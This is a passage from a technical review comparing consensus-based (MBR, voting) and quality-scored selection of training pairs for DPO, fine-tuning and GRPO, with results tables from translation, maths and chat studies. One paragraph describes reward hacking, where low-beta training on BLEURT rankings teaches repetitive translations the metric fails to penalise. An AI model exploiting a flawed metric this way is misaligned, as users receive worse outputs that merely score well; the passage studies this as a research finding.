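| 0.1 | 9.9 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.3 | 11.8 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 64.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 16.4 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
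| 0.9 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 77.9 |

At β = 0.1, BLEURT rose by 4.2 points, while COMET fell by 5.7 points and BLEU by more than a third. Yang and colleagues noticed repetitive translations at low β, which BLEU and COMET penalise heavily. BLEURT apparently doesn't, so training on its rankings at low β passes that flaw on to the model, a form of reward hacking that occurs here without a reward model. A developer who monitored only BLEURT would have chosen β = 0.3, one of the two worst settings by the other metrics.

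The method also failed on one model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOMZ-mt on human translations, including 20,000 between French and English, then applied DPO. From French to English, BLEURT fell from 76.9 to 76.4, COMET from 86.6 to 83.4 and BLEU from 44.2 to 27.3, because the model kept writing after the translation should have ended. They note that DPO had a weak signal to learn from because MBR did not consistently improve this model's translations between French and English. With the 8 samples used for training, MBR had raised BLEURT by only 0.4 and COMET by only 0.1 from French to English.

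Yang and colleagues' explanation is plausible but incomplete. A small gain means that the top-ranked sample was hardly better than the beam search output, but DPO trained on the gap between the top and bottom samples, which they don't report for this case. A weak signal might explain a lack of improvement, but a 17-point fall in BLEU suggests that the model learned something harmful from the pairs, perhaps a preference for longer outputs. Checking whether MBR improves a model's outputs on a separate metric is still an easy test to run before training on MBR rankings.

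### Vote share as a filter and a weight

When outputs end in a short answer, the vote share directly measures agreement. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses it to decide which prompts to keep and how much each pair should count. For each mathematics problem, the method samples k = 8 solutions. The chosen output is a random solution with the most common answer, and the rejected output is one with the least common answer. The method drops the problem if the most common answer has less than a threshold share of the votes, which was half in the first round of training.

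Each remaining pair gets a weight w, the vote share of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. This is the consensus margin with exact match as the utility. If six samples give 42, one gives 40 and one gives 12, then w = 6/8 − 1/8 = 0.625. If four give 42 and four give 40, the problem passes the threshold but w = 0, so it has no effect. The loss is

loss = w · ( DPO loss ) − ( α · w / |y⁺| ) · log π(y⁺|x)

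The second part directly raises the probability of the chosen output, which counteracts DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected outputs. |y⁺| is the chosen output's length in tokens. Prasad and colleagues set α = 1. In the DPO loss, they set β = 0.5 and use the model from the start of the current round as π₀.

They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models for two rounds without correct answers, adding problems written by a model. For comparison, they also trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using the same loss with w = 1. The figures are percentages of problems solved with greedy decoding.

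| Test | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Two rounds with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 41.2 | 61.0 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| MATH, competition problems | 14.5 | 17.4 | 19.7 | 20.3 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 11.6 | 17.0 | 18.1 | – |

On both mathematics sets, a model trained on pairs chosen by vote scored within a point of one trained on pairs chosen using correct answers. The starting model for these sets was a base model with no instruction training, so part of the 22.7-point gain on GSM8K may come from learning how to set out a solution. For ZebraLogic, training used the test puzzles themselves, but not their solutions.

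The weight helped less than the choice of pairs. Setting w = 1 for the same pairs lowered first-round accuracy from 61.0% to 58.5% on GSM8K and from 17.4% to 15.9% on MATH. In the second round, the differences shrank to about a point. With voting over eight samples, the unweighted second-round model scored higher on MATH (25.6%) than the weighted one (24.6%), although Prasad and colleagues say that the weighted loss did better in every case.

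They also varied the threshold on MATH. The accuracy gap in this table is the percentage of chosen outputs that were correct minus the percentage of rejected outputs that were correct.

| Minimum vote share | Accuracy gap | Training pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 68 points | 700 | 14.8% |

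A stricter threshold gave more reliable labels, but at 70% too few pairs remained and nearly all the improvement disappeared. The pairs that pass a strict filter also come from problems the model already solves consistently, so the model may learn less from them.

Answers with larger vote shares were more often correct. Prasad and colleagues measured this association with Somers' D, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for a perfect match. It was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. On GSM8K it fell to 0.39 with two samples, because answers then rarely receive more than one vote. On all three datasets, ArmoRM, a reward model, ranked a wrong solution above a correct one more often than voting did. Voting produced more ties, but a tie has a weight of zero, so it removes a training pair without adding a wrong label.

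This protection fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. A wrong answer with seven of eight votes passes every threshold in the table and gets a weight of 0.75, the highest possible with eight samples and two different answers. As noted earlier, GPT-4.1 was often wrong on hard science questions even when its samples agreed.

Training on votes also leaves fewer preference pairs to learn from, because the model becomes more consistent and all eight samples agree on more problems. Prasad and colleagues had to draw eight more samples at a temperature of 1.2 to find a rejected answer for such problems, and a third round of training added less than a point.

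### Pairs ranked by a reward model

The gap between a reward model's scores doesn't shrink merely because the samples agree, and drawing more samples almost always raises the top score and lowers the bottom one. The usual recipe samples about five answers and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that more samples can make this recipe worse. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs ranked by ArmoRM, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

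To find out which pairs work, they treated the scores for each prompt as normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They marked seven positions: the lowest score, the highest score, and the samples closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They then trained each of four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairs of positions. The table shows win rates from a follow-up experiment with 400 samples per prompt. The untrained model scored 23.8%.

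| Rejected output | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Pairs with small score margins gave poor training results, as they did in translation, but pairs with the largest margin weren't the best either. When the chosen output was the highest-scoring one, using a rejected output at μ − 2σ instead of the lowest-scoring one added 7 points. Using a rejected output at the mean gave a result less than 1 point below that.

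This helps reconcile two findings that appear to conflict. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of rejected outputs has little influence, while Xiao and colleagues call the rejected output's position crucial. In the table, the position hardly matters between μ − 2σ and μ but matters a great deal outside that range. A rejected output near the top is too similar in quality to the chosen one, and one at the bottom is an outlier. With 400 normally distributed scores, the lowest is about three standard deviations below the mean, so the model learns to avoid a kind of answer it would almost never give.

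Xiao and colleagues explain the decline through saturation. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of n scores is roughly 2σ · √(2 log n), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. They put this gap into the DPO loss in place of the difference in rewards. As n grows, the log of the logistic function of the gap approaches zero and the learning signal fades. But the difference inside the DPO loss comes from the language models, not the reward model, and it is zero for every pair at the start of training. The argument therefore also requires the model to learn to separate extreme pairs very quickly. Their loss curves support this, since pairs of the highest and lowest scores reached the lowest training loss of the six pairings they plotted, though not the best win rate.

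Their recipe takes the chosen output from all n samples and uses the worst of five random samples as the rejected output. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although for normally distributed scores it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The table suggests this imprecision is harmless, since win rates rose on all four models as n went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop after 100 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

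With 400 samples, the recipe reached 49.1% on that model. The usual five-sample recipe reached 45.2% in the paper's own run but 48.2% in the earlier work it followed, so the improvement is between about 1 and 4 points. The smaller differences in the table are similarly uncertain.

### How many candidates to rank

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, ask what a reward model learns from such pairs. They assume a true score that ranks the outputs, and start with a simple case in which the chosen output is the best of N and the rejected output is a separate random sample. Let F(y) be the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than y. If no single output is very probable, their exact formula for the learned reward is approximately

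r(x, y) ≈ (N − 1) · log F(y) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The learned reward depends on y only through its rank, so changing the true scores without changing their order would leave the learned reward the same. If the outputs were ranked by consensus instead, the reward model would learn their consensus ranks.

Raising N widens the learned margins. The margin between outputs at the 90th and 50th percentiles is 0.59 when N = 2 and 8.8 when N = 16. Wider margins make training errors less likely to reverse the order of two outputs. But a larger N also narrows the range of comparisons. If the rejected output is drawn at random from the other N − 1 candidates, both outputs come from the bottom half of the distribution for one prompt in four when N = 2, but only one in 65,536 when N = 16. The reward model then gets almost no examples of how to rank two mediocre answers. Pukdee and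 colleagues call this a loss of connectivity, because fewer chains of comparisons link outputs of different quality.

They advise using a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are plentiful. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, a set of instructions, a small N caught up with a large N but did not exceed its accuracy. There, 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs with N = 16 and required generating half as many answers.

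The choice of samples can also make a comparison easier to learn. The margin between two outputs grows with the share of samples that rank between them, which Pukdee and colleagues call the between mass. They tested this by changing how often answers of different quality appeared among the candidates. For safety, adding lower-scoring answers improved the reward model, and adding high-scoring ones made it worse. Adding high-scoring answers also hurt for GSM8K, because the useful comparison was between a correct solution and a plausible wrong one.

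These experiments measured reward models, not language models trained on the pairs. DPO fits its implicit reward with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so a similar trade-off is likely and may partly explain why best-worst pairs got worse at 400 samples. Pukdee and colleagues leave the effect on the final language model to future work.

### Large margins and hard pairs

Other studies disagree about whether to prefer pairs with large margins. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this on image generators, with four images and six possible pairs per prompt. Training on the largest-margin pairs gave the best results, followed by training on all pairs and then on the smallest-margin pairs. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) argues theoretically that large margins speed up DPO if the model's own probabilities favour the same output.

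By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports better results from pairs with a small gap. Its gap comes from the language model's own log probability ratios, the quantity inside the DPO loss, whereas the image study used an external reward model. Both findings can hold, because a large external margin suggests that the label is right, and a small implicit gap suggests that the model has not yet learned it. On this view, the most useful pairs would have a large external margin and a small implicit gap.

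*Less is More* (2025) recommends the opposite treatment of the implicit gap. It combines implicit margins with margins from external reward models, and gives low priority to any pair for which even one source has a small margin. This guards against relying on one scorer's mistakes, but also removes pairs that the model finds hard.

A developer can also keep every pair and include the margin in the loss. Some methods multiply the loss by the margin, as Prasad and colleagues do with votes, while others require a wider gap between the log probability ratios when the margin is larger. The numerical margin may not be the best measure of preference strength. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) infers margins from judgements about which of two pairs shows the clearer preference. With little training data, using these margins gave a win rate 17 percentage points higher than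 using the margins in UltraFeedback's ratings.

Any fixed cut-off for margins must also be retuned for each model and dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reduces the weight of pairs once their gap passes a threshold, and keeping 99.9% of pairs below that threshold required a value of 0.45 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama-3. Consensus margins also vary with sampling temperature, because lowering it makes the candidates more alike and shrinks the differences between their scores.

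## Do models trained on consensus choices beat models trained on quality-scored choices?

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test. They built preference pairs with each selection rule and trained the same models on each set. They used Prometheus-2-7B to rank the candidates in both cases, but gave it a pseudo-reference only for MBR, not for best-of-N.

### One judge, two sets of pairs

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-2 7B and 13B to follow instructions, each on 3,000 examples from UltraChat, a set of conversations written by GPT-3.5. They avoided the official chat versions because those would have brought in preferences from earlier training.

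Each model then went through three rounds of DPO with β = 0.1. In every round, the current model generated 12 candidates for each of 3,000 new prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates formed the preference pair. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent, and scores on the first turn of MT-Bench. All models used greedy decoding except in the second row, where MBR selected from 30 candidates.

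| Model | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.18 | 8.24 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Starting model with MBR decoding | 9.99 | 13.6 | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| Fine-tuned on 12,000 UltraChat examples | 6.35 | 9.40 | 5.55 | 6.26 |
| Best-of-N pairs, round 1 | 5.78 | 10.3 | 5.78 | 6.08 |
| Best-of-N pairs, round 2 | 6.22 | 11.2 | 5.91 | 6.41 |
| Best-of-N pairs, round 3 | 6.40 | 12.8 | 5.88 | 6.56 |
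| MBR pairs, round 1 | 5.68 | 10.8 | 5.78 | 6.48 |
| MBR pairs, round 2 | 7.22 | 13.9 | 6.11 | 6.73 |
| MBR pairs, round 3 | 8.86 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |

After three rounds, the models trained on MBR pairs scored higher than those trained on best-of-N pairs at both model sizes, by about 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and by 0.26 and 0.19 on MT-Bench. Compared with the starting models, training on MBR pairs raised AlpacaEval scores by 3.7 and 7.1 points, while training on best-of-N pairs raised them by 1.2 and 4.6.

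After the first round, the only clear difference was on MT-Bench at 13B, where the model trained on MBR pairs led by 0.40. At 7B, the model trained on best-of-N pairs led by 0.1 points on AlpacaEval, and the two models tied on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval gap at 13B grew from 0.5 points to 2.7 in the second round and then stayed about the same, while the gap at 7B kept growing. Each round's candidates come from the previous round's model, so a small advantage in the pairs or a quirk of the judge can build up over several rounds.

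With 805 prompts, win rates in this range have standard errors of roughly 0.9 to 1.3 points, so a 2.5-point gap at one model size could still be luck. The gap is more convincing because it appears at both sizes and on both benchmarks. But Wu and colleagues give one result per setting, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

Training on MBR pairs also recovered most of the benefit of MBR decoding. With greedy decoding, the trained 13B model beat the starting model with MBR decoding on both benchmarks. The 7B model did so on MT-Bench but fell about a point short on AlpacaEval. Best-of-N pairs improved the 7B model much less, and its AlpacaEval score matched that of the model fine-tuned on 12,000 UltraChat examples.

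Neither kind of training changed scores by more than 0.3 points on MMLU, ARC or HellaSwag, three multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the best-of-N models scored 0.9 and 0.8 points higher than the MBR models. If consensus rewards popular errors, the MBR models should score lower, as they did, but the difference is too small to count as evidence.

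### Length, people and judge calls

Models trained on MBR pairs wrote longer answers after every round, while best-of-N training lengthened answers only slightly. MT-Bench doesn't correct for length, so some of MBR's lead there may come from a preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval does correct for length, so its result is better evidence, although no statistical correction can fully separate useful detail from padding.

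People also clearly preferred both trained models to the starting model. Volunteers compared each trained 13B model's answers with the starting model's on 60 prompts. The MBR-trained model won 28 comparisons, lost 6 and drew 26, while the best-of-N model won 20, lost 7 and drew 33. The difference of eight wins could be due to chance, and the volunteers never compared the two trained models directly.

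As in the decoding experiments, MBR makes many more judge calls than best-of-N: 132 per prompt instead of 12, with 12 candidates. Tied grades under best-of-N can now make the choice of both outputs in a pair partly arbitrary. Wu and colleagues did not train a model on pairs ranked by repeated grading without a reference, which would have evened out the calls, or on pairs ranked by Starling, the reward model whose best-of-N choices had slightly outscored Prometheus MBR on MT-Bench. Either comparison could shrink or remove the gap between the trained models.

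Another limitation is that the Llama-2 models date from 2023 and started out weak. They won only 5% to 8% of comparisons with an older GPT-4 before training, so they had a lot of room to improve. Wu and colleagues also trained one newer model, Llama-3 8B, on MBR pairs. Its MT-Bench score rose from 6.70 to 7.55 with Prometheus as the judge, and to 7.52 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the official instruction-tuned version of the same base model. A model can therefore learn from a judge of its own size and family, but this experiment did not include best-of-N training for comparison.

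Wu and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The comparison appears to have no published replication from 2025 or 2026, either by another group or on a current model.

### Consensus without a judge

When Wu and colleagues replaced the judge with ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, training on consensus pairs barely improved the models. After three rounds, the 7B model's AlpacaEval win rate had risen from 5.18% to 5.42%. The 13B model's had risen from 8.24% to 8.31%, assuming two columns in the paper's table are swapped, as they appear to be. Both models did slightly better after two rounds than after three.

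Best-of-N pairs from Prometheus therefore beat consensus pairs from ROUGE by 1.0 and 4.5 points. Consensus choices made better training data than quality-scored choices when the utility was a judge, and worse training data when it was word overlap.

ROUGE came much closer to best-of-N when the two rules were used only to select outputs than when they were used for training. Part of its gain over greedy decoding in selection came from sampling, but the trained models used greedy decoding. A model may also learn little from pairs that favour typical wording if its greedy answer is already typical.

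The choice of judge mattered far more than how the pairs were made. Adding the middle-ranked candidate, a scheme borrowed from translation, raised the 7B model's AlpacaEval score from 8.86% to 8.88% and slightly lowered its MT-Bench score.

### What the rejected output adds

Wu and colleagues also trained the 7B model on the MBR choices with supervised fine-tuning, using the same prompts as for DPO but without the rejected candidates.

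| Round | AlpacaEval, fine-tuning | AlpacaEval, DPO | MT-Bench, fine-tuning | MT-Bench, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.52 | 5.68 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 7.22 | 5.43 | 6.11 |
| 3 | 6.48 | 8.86 | 5.51 | 6.14 |

Fine-tuning raised the AlpacaEval score by 1.3 points after three rounds, about a third of DPO's gain, and hardly changed the MT-Bench score. DPO needs a rejected output for every prompt, but the selector has already scored all 12 candidates, so getting one takes no extra generation or scoring.

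The formula from Pan and colleagues for where DPO training ends suggests why the rejected output helps. Suppose a worked example appears in half of a model's answers, in 60% of the chosen outputs and in 40% of the rejected ones, and the answers differ in no other way. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to include an example 60% of the time. DPO raises the ratio of the chosen to the rejected distribution to the power 1/β, which is 10 here. The odds of including an example, which started even, become (1.5 / 0.67)¹⁰, or about 3,300 to 1.

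Real training stops well before that point, but it moves the model in the same direction. Fine-tuning imitates the chosen outputs, while DPO exaggerates whatever distinguishes them from the rejected ones. This exaggeration may explain how a trained model can beat the decoding rule that picked its data. It would also turn a slight bias toward longer answers in the selection rule into a strong one in the model, which is consistent with answers growing much less under fine-tuning than under DPO.

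This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rejected output, because Wu and colleagues used a different optimiser, batch size and number of passes for each method, and a learning rate ten times higher for fine-tuning. Length may also account for part of the difference on MT-Bench.

### Fine-tuning on each selector's translations

Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, compared the two kinds of selector without using rejected outputs. They used a teacher model to generate 256 translations of each source sentence, then selected one of these using MBR with BLEURT and one using MetricX-XXL-QE, a QE metric. They then fine-tuned a student model with 375 million parameters on one set of choices or the other.

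The selectors use different metrics, so this comparison is less controlled than one that uses the same metric for both. But the two metrics are similarly accurate. Measured against expert ratings, both ranked pairs of translation systems correctly 76.9% of the time. On individual translations, accuracy was 57.5% for BLEURT and 59.1% for the QE metric.

In some experiments the student was its own teacher. In others the teacher was PaLM-2 Bison, a large Google model that Finkelstein and colleagues had first fine-tuned on human translations. The table shows English-to-German results on the 2020 version of COMET, with beam search. "Human-tuned" means the student had already been fine-tuned on about 30,000 human translations.

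| Teacher | Source sentences | Student's starting point | MBR choices | QE choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 30,000 | Base | 58.02 | 59.63 |
| Itself | 200,000 | Base | 59.94 | 60.49 |
| Itself | 200,000 | Human-tuned | 61.49 | 61.11 |
| PaLM-2 | 200,000 | Base | 63.51 | 62.34 |
| PaLM-2 | 200,000 | Human-tuned | 63.62 | 62.35 |

For comparison, the base student scored 57.79 before this training and 60.95 after fine-tuning on human translations. Fine-tuning on its own beam search output lowered its score to 57.08, so the improvement from this training depended on selection and not just on further training.

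In self-training with 30,000 sentences, QE choices were clearly better than MBR choices. They were also better from German to English, where they gave 55.10 against 53.31 for MBR choices. With 200,000 sentences, the two were about equal. The base student scored higher with QE choices on the 2020 version of COMET, but 0.15 higher with MBR choices on the 2022 version.

With PaLM-2 as the teacher, students trained on MBR choices scored more than a point higher than those trained on QE choices. BLEURT and the 2020 version of COMET were trained on the same human ratings, which could favour MBR. But the MBR-trained students also scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher on MetricX-XXL, even though it is the reference-based counterpart of the metric used to select the QE data, so shared metric bias is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

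Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that the small student's samples were poor substitutes for references, while PaLM-2's were good enough. This fits the earlier finding that MBR needs a reasonably good generating model. Another possible reason is that QE selection worked badly on PaLM-2, whose COMET score on the test set was 63.23 with greedy decoding, 63.76 with MBR and only 60.86 with QE reranking. Yet the human-tuned student did better with PaLM-2's QE choices (62.35) than with its greedy translations (61.61), so a teacher's COMET score doesn't reliably predict how well a student trained on its output will do.

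Professional translators counted 1.42 error points per segment for the base model, 1.18 for the human-tuned student, 1.10 after that student was trained further on its own QE choices, and 1.09 after it was trained further on PaLM-2's. This is good evidence that training on quality-scored choices works, but there is no matching human evidence for MBR because the translators did not rate students trained on MBR choices.

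MBR's lead also has to be weighed against the extra processor time it needs. Scoring 256 candidates took 7.65 minutes of processor time per sentence with MBR and 4.2 seconds with QE, even though the QE metric ran on older hardware. For 200,000 sentences, that is about 25,500 processor-hours with MBR and 230 with QE. A student trained on QE choices from 32 candidates did as well as one trained on QE choices from 256. Finkelstein and colleagues did not test whether the same is true for MBR, but if it is, MBR would need one sixty-fourth as many comparisons.

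A second round of QE fine-tuning on the same 30,000 sentences lowered the score from 59.63 to 58.06. MBR decoding also lowered the score of the student trained on 30,000 MBR choices, from 58.02 to 55.21, whereas QE reranking raised it to 60.03. Once a model has been trained on a metric's choices, selecting with that metric again may mostly find outputs that the metric scores too highly. Wu and colleagues' model kept improving over three rounds with the same judge, but they used new prompts each time and trained on pairs of outputs.

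### Marking errors in translations

Consensus can also be used to choose among structured outputs. In error span detection, a model reads a source sentence and its translation, then lists the wrong passages and labels each as a major or minor error. In *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 such annotations per translation from Llama-3.3 70B and used MBR to choose among them.

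Their utility, SoftF1, weights each character by the severity of any error marked there, then measures how closely two annotations agree. If one annotation marks 10 characters of a 100-character translation as a minor error and another marks nothing, ordinary F1 is 0, while SoftF1 is about 0.95. Small changes in SoftF1 can therefore reflect substantial changes in what a model marks.

Lyu and colleagues trained the model with DPO on the best and worst annotations, using about 100,000 translations. A follow-up paper, *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (Lyu, Song and Qu, 2026), applied the idea to Qwen3-30B over three rounds and compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning. It also fine-tuned the model on human annotations of the same translations. The table combines results from both studies. The first two columns measure how well the error counts rank translation systems and individual translations,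 and the last two measure overlap with human annotations. All rows except the second use greedy decoding.

| Model and training | Systems | Translations | SoftF1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3, untrained | 0.820 | 0.567 | 0.922 | 0.475 |
| Llama-3.3, untrained, MBR with 256 samples | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.932 | 0.513 |
| Llama-3.3, DPO on MBR pairs | 0.857 | 0.572 | 0.938 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3, untrained | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.874 | 0.396 |
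| Qwen3, fine-tuned on human annotations | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.915 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned on MBR choices, round 1 | 0.851 | 0.578 | 0.920 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned on MBR choices, round 3 | 0.857 | 0.530 | 0.939 | 0.577 |
| Qwen3, DPO on MBR pairs, round 1 | 0.843 | 0.569 | 0.928 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3, DPO on MBR pairs, round 3 | 0.849 | 0.572 | 0.933 | 0.538 |

The trained Llama model, using one greedy output, matched or slightly exceeded MBR with 256 samples on every measure. SoftF1 favours this method because it was also the utility function, but the result also holds on the other three measures. Neither study trained a model on annotations chosen by a quality score, so the studies show that a model can learn consensus choices, but not that these choices are better than quality-scored ones.

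In the Qwen3 experiments, one round of fine-tuning on MBR choices beat fine-tuning on human annotations on all four measures. Human annotators often disagree about translation errors, so a consensus of 256 samples may give a more consistent target than one person's labels.

The rejected output had a different effect here than in chat. By the third round, fine-tuning on the chosen annotations alone had overtaken DPO on both overlap measures, but its accuracy in ranking individual translations had fallen from 0.578 to 0.530, while DPO's held steady. KTO, which learns from chosen and rejected outputs separately instead of in pairs, ended with 0.571 on ranking and 0.575 on F1, close to the better of the other two methods on each measure. One possible explanation is that repeated fine-tuning on consensus choices makes the model mark fewer errors, which would improve overlap on translations without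 errors but leave more translations tied when ranked by error count.

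## Can agreement itself be the reward in reinforcement learning?

In the DPO and fine-tuning experiments so far, the model stays fixed while it generates the candidates for a round of training, whereas in reinforcement learning it generates new outputs at every step. If the reward is agreement, the texts each output must agree with therefore change as the model changes. This can improve a model well beyond what its first samples suggest, but it can also teach the model to give the same wrong answer every time.

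### Consensus GRPO

Consensus GRPO (C-GRPO), by Ichihara and colleagues, is ordinary GRPO with the consensus score as the reward. For each prompt, the model samples a group of G outputs, and each output's reward is its average utility against the group:

rᵢ = (1/G) · Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Translations A to D in the earlier train example had consensus scores of 0.79, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.57, which GRPO turns into advantages of about 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and −1.7. MBR would output A and discard the rest. C-GRPO makes A, B and C more probable and D much less probable.

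After training, a single generation replaces the G generations and G² comparisons of MBR decoding.

Ichihara and colleagues prove that the average update points in the direction that raises expected utility, which is the quantity MBR maximises. The proof makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The reward is the exact expected utility, not an estimate from the group.
- Each output counts as a single action, and all outputs have the same length.
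- The group's standard deviation is unrelated to the direction of the update. In practice both come from the same samples, so this is only approximately true. The variant with Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation and doesn't need this assumption.
- The objective is smooth, the updates have limited variance, and the model that generates the samples can produce any output the updated model can.

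A second theorem shows that the average squared gradient over T training steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Training therefore approaches a point where small changes to the model no longer raise expected utility, but the model at that point can still be bad. The proof also assumes that each output's expected utility stays fixed as the model changes, even though the pseudo-references come from that model.

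### Results in translation, summarisation and bias

Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to translate from English into Japanese, Chinese and German. They used BLEURT as the utility, with groups of 32 outputs and no KL penalty. They evaluated the translations with COMET, which they did not use in training. The averages below for each model come from the paper's results for individual language pairs.

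| Method | Both models | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.616 | 0.631 | 0.600 |
| GRPO with a random reward | 0.638 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| Fine-tuning on MBR outputs | 0.672 | 0.766 | 0.577 |
| MBR decoding, 32 samples | 0.711 | 0.751 | 0.670 |
| GRPO with the model as its own judge | 0.714 | 0.706 | 0.721 |
| C-GRPO | 0.719 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| C-Dr.GRPO | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.741 |
| GRPO with human references | 0.787 | 0.801 | 0.773 |

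C-Dr.GRPO, the version without GRPO's two divisions, had the best average of the methods that use no human references. Its improvement was about three quarters of what GRPO achieved with human references.

The ranking of methods depends heavily on the model. On Llama, simple fine-tuning on MBR outputs did best among the methods that don't use references, and C-GRPO scored lower than MBR decoding. On Mistral, the same fine-tuning made the model worse, while both versions of C-GRPO beat MBR. Nearly all of C-Dr.GRPO's lead over MBR in the overall average therefore comes from Mistral.

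The random reward is a useful control because GRPO can improve some models even when the reward contains no information. Its effect was small on average but large for Chinese, where it raised Llama's score from 0.667 to 0.720. C-GRPO reached 0.723 on the same test, so agreement added almost nothing. For Japanese, the random reward slightly lowered Llama's score while C-GRPO raised it from 0.530 to 0.759, which is much better evidence that agreement helped.

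In the self-judging baseline, the model graded its own translations from 0 to 1. It came close to C-GRPO, but only with a prompt that told the judge to give zero to any translation not entirely in the target language. With a prompt that asked for a grade from 1 to 5 and had no such rule, the average fell to about 0.46 (from the individual results; the paper's text gives 0.465), far below the untrained models. C-GRPO avoids this risk because BLEURT needs no prompt, but it depends on BLEURT instead.

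Ichihara and colleagues also ran tests on XSum, where the task is to summarize a news article in one sentence, and on JBBQ, a set of Japanese questions that test for social bias. XSum summaries are scored by ROUGE-Lsum against human summaries, and JBBQ scores are the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | XSum, Llama | XSum, Mistral | JBBQ, Llama | JBBQ, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.362 | 0.231 | 42.6 | 26.8 |
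| MBR decoding | 0.365 | 0.247 | 48.0 | 31.0 |
| Self-judging | 0.254 | 0.222 | 46.0 | 27.4 |
| C-GRPO | 0.410 | 0.247 | 49.0 | 34.4 |
| C-Dr.GRPO | 0.416 | 0.232 | – | – |

On Llama, C-GRPO improved the summaries' ROUGE score far more than MBR did, although its BLEURT score against the human summaries was no higher (0.643, compared with 0.646 for MBR). One possible reason for the larger ROUGE gain is that training might fix a fault shared by all the untrained model's samples, such as being too long, whereas selecting from those samples can't. On Mistral, C-GRPO only matched MBR.

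The JBBQ test had 500 questions, so Llama's lead over MBR is five questions. Many of the questions don't give enough information to answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". A model that simply learned to say "unknown" more often would also score higher.

Summaries from the two smallest Qwen2 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, got worse after C-GRPO. This would be expected if the models produced too few good samples for agreement to favour them, but Ichihara and colleagues did not test that explanation.

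C-GRPO also saves time only when it is used on enough inputs to make up for its training. On XSum, training and evaluation took about 5 hours on one A100 processor, while MBR took about 2 hours for every 500 articles. Ichihara and colleagues estimate that C-GRPO takes less total time than MBR after roughly 1,300 inputs.

### Where the objective leads

The theorem gives the direction of each update but doesn't show where repeated updates lead. The following derivation, which is not a finding of the C-GRPO paper, works this out for a single prompt.

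Let pᵢ be the model's probability of output i, and uᵢⱼ the utility of output i against output j. The expected reward is the average agreement between two independent samples:

J = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ · pⱼ · uᵢⱼ

The consensus score of output i is cᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ · uᵢⱼ. An ordinary policy-gradient step treats these scores as fixed rewards and moves the model in the direction Σᵢ cᵢ · ∇pᵢ, where ∇pᵢ is the gradient of pᵢ with respect to the model's parameters. But each output affects J twice, as a candidate and as a pseudo-reference, so the product rule gives two terms. If u is symmetric, the terms are equal:

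∇J = 2 · Σᵢ cᵢ · ∇pᵢ

The factor of 2 changes only the step size. Training on consensus scores therefore maximises J, even though the pseudo-references change as the model changes.

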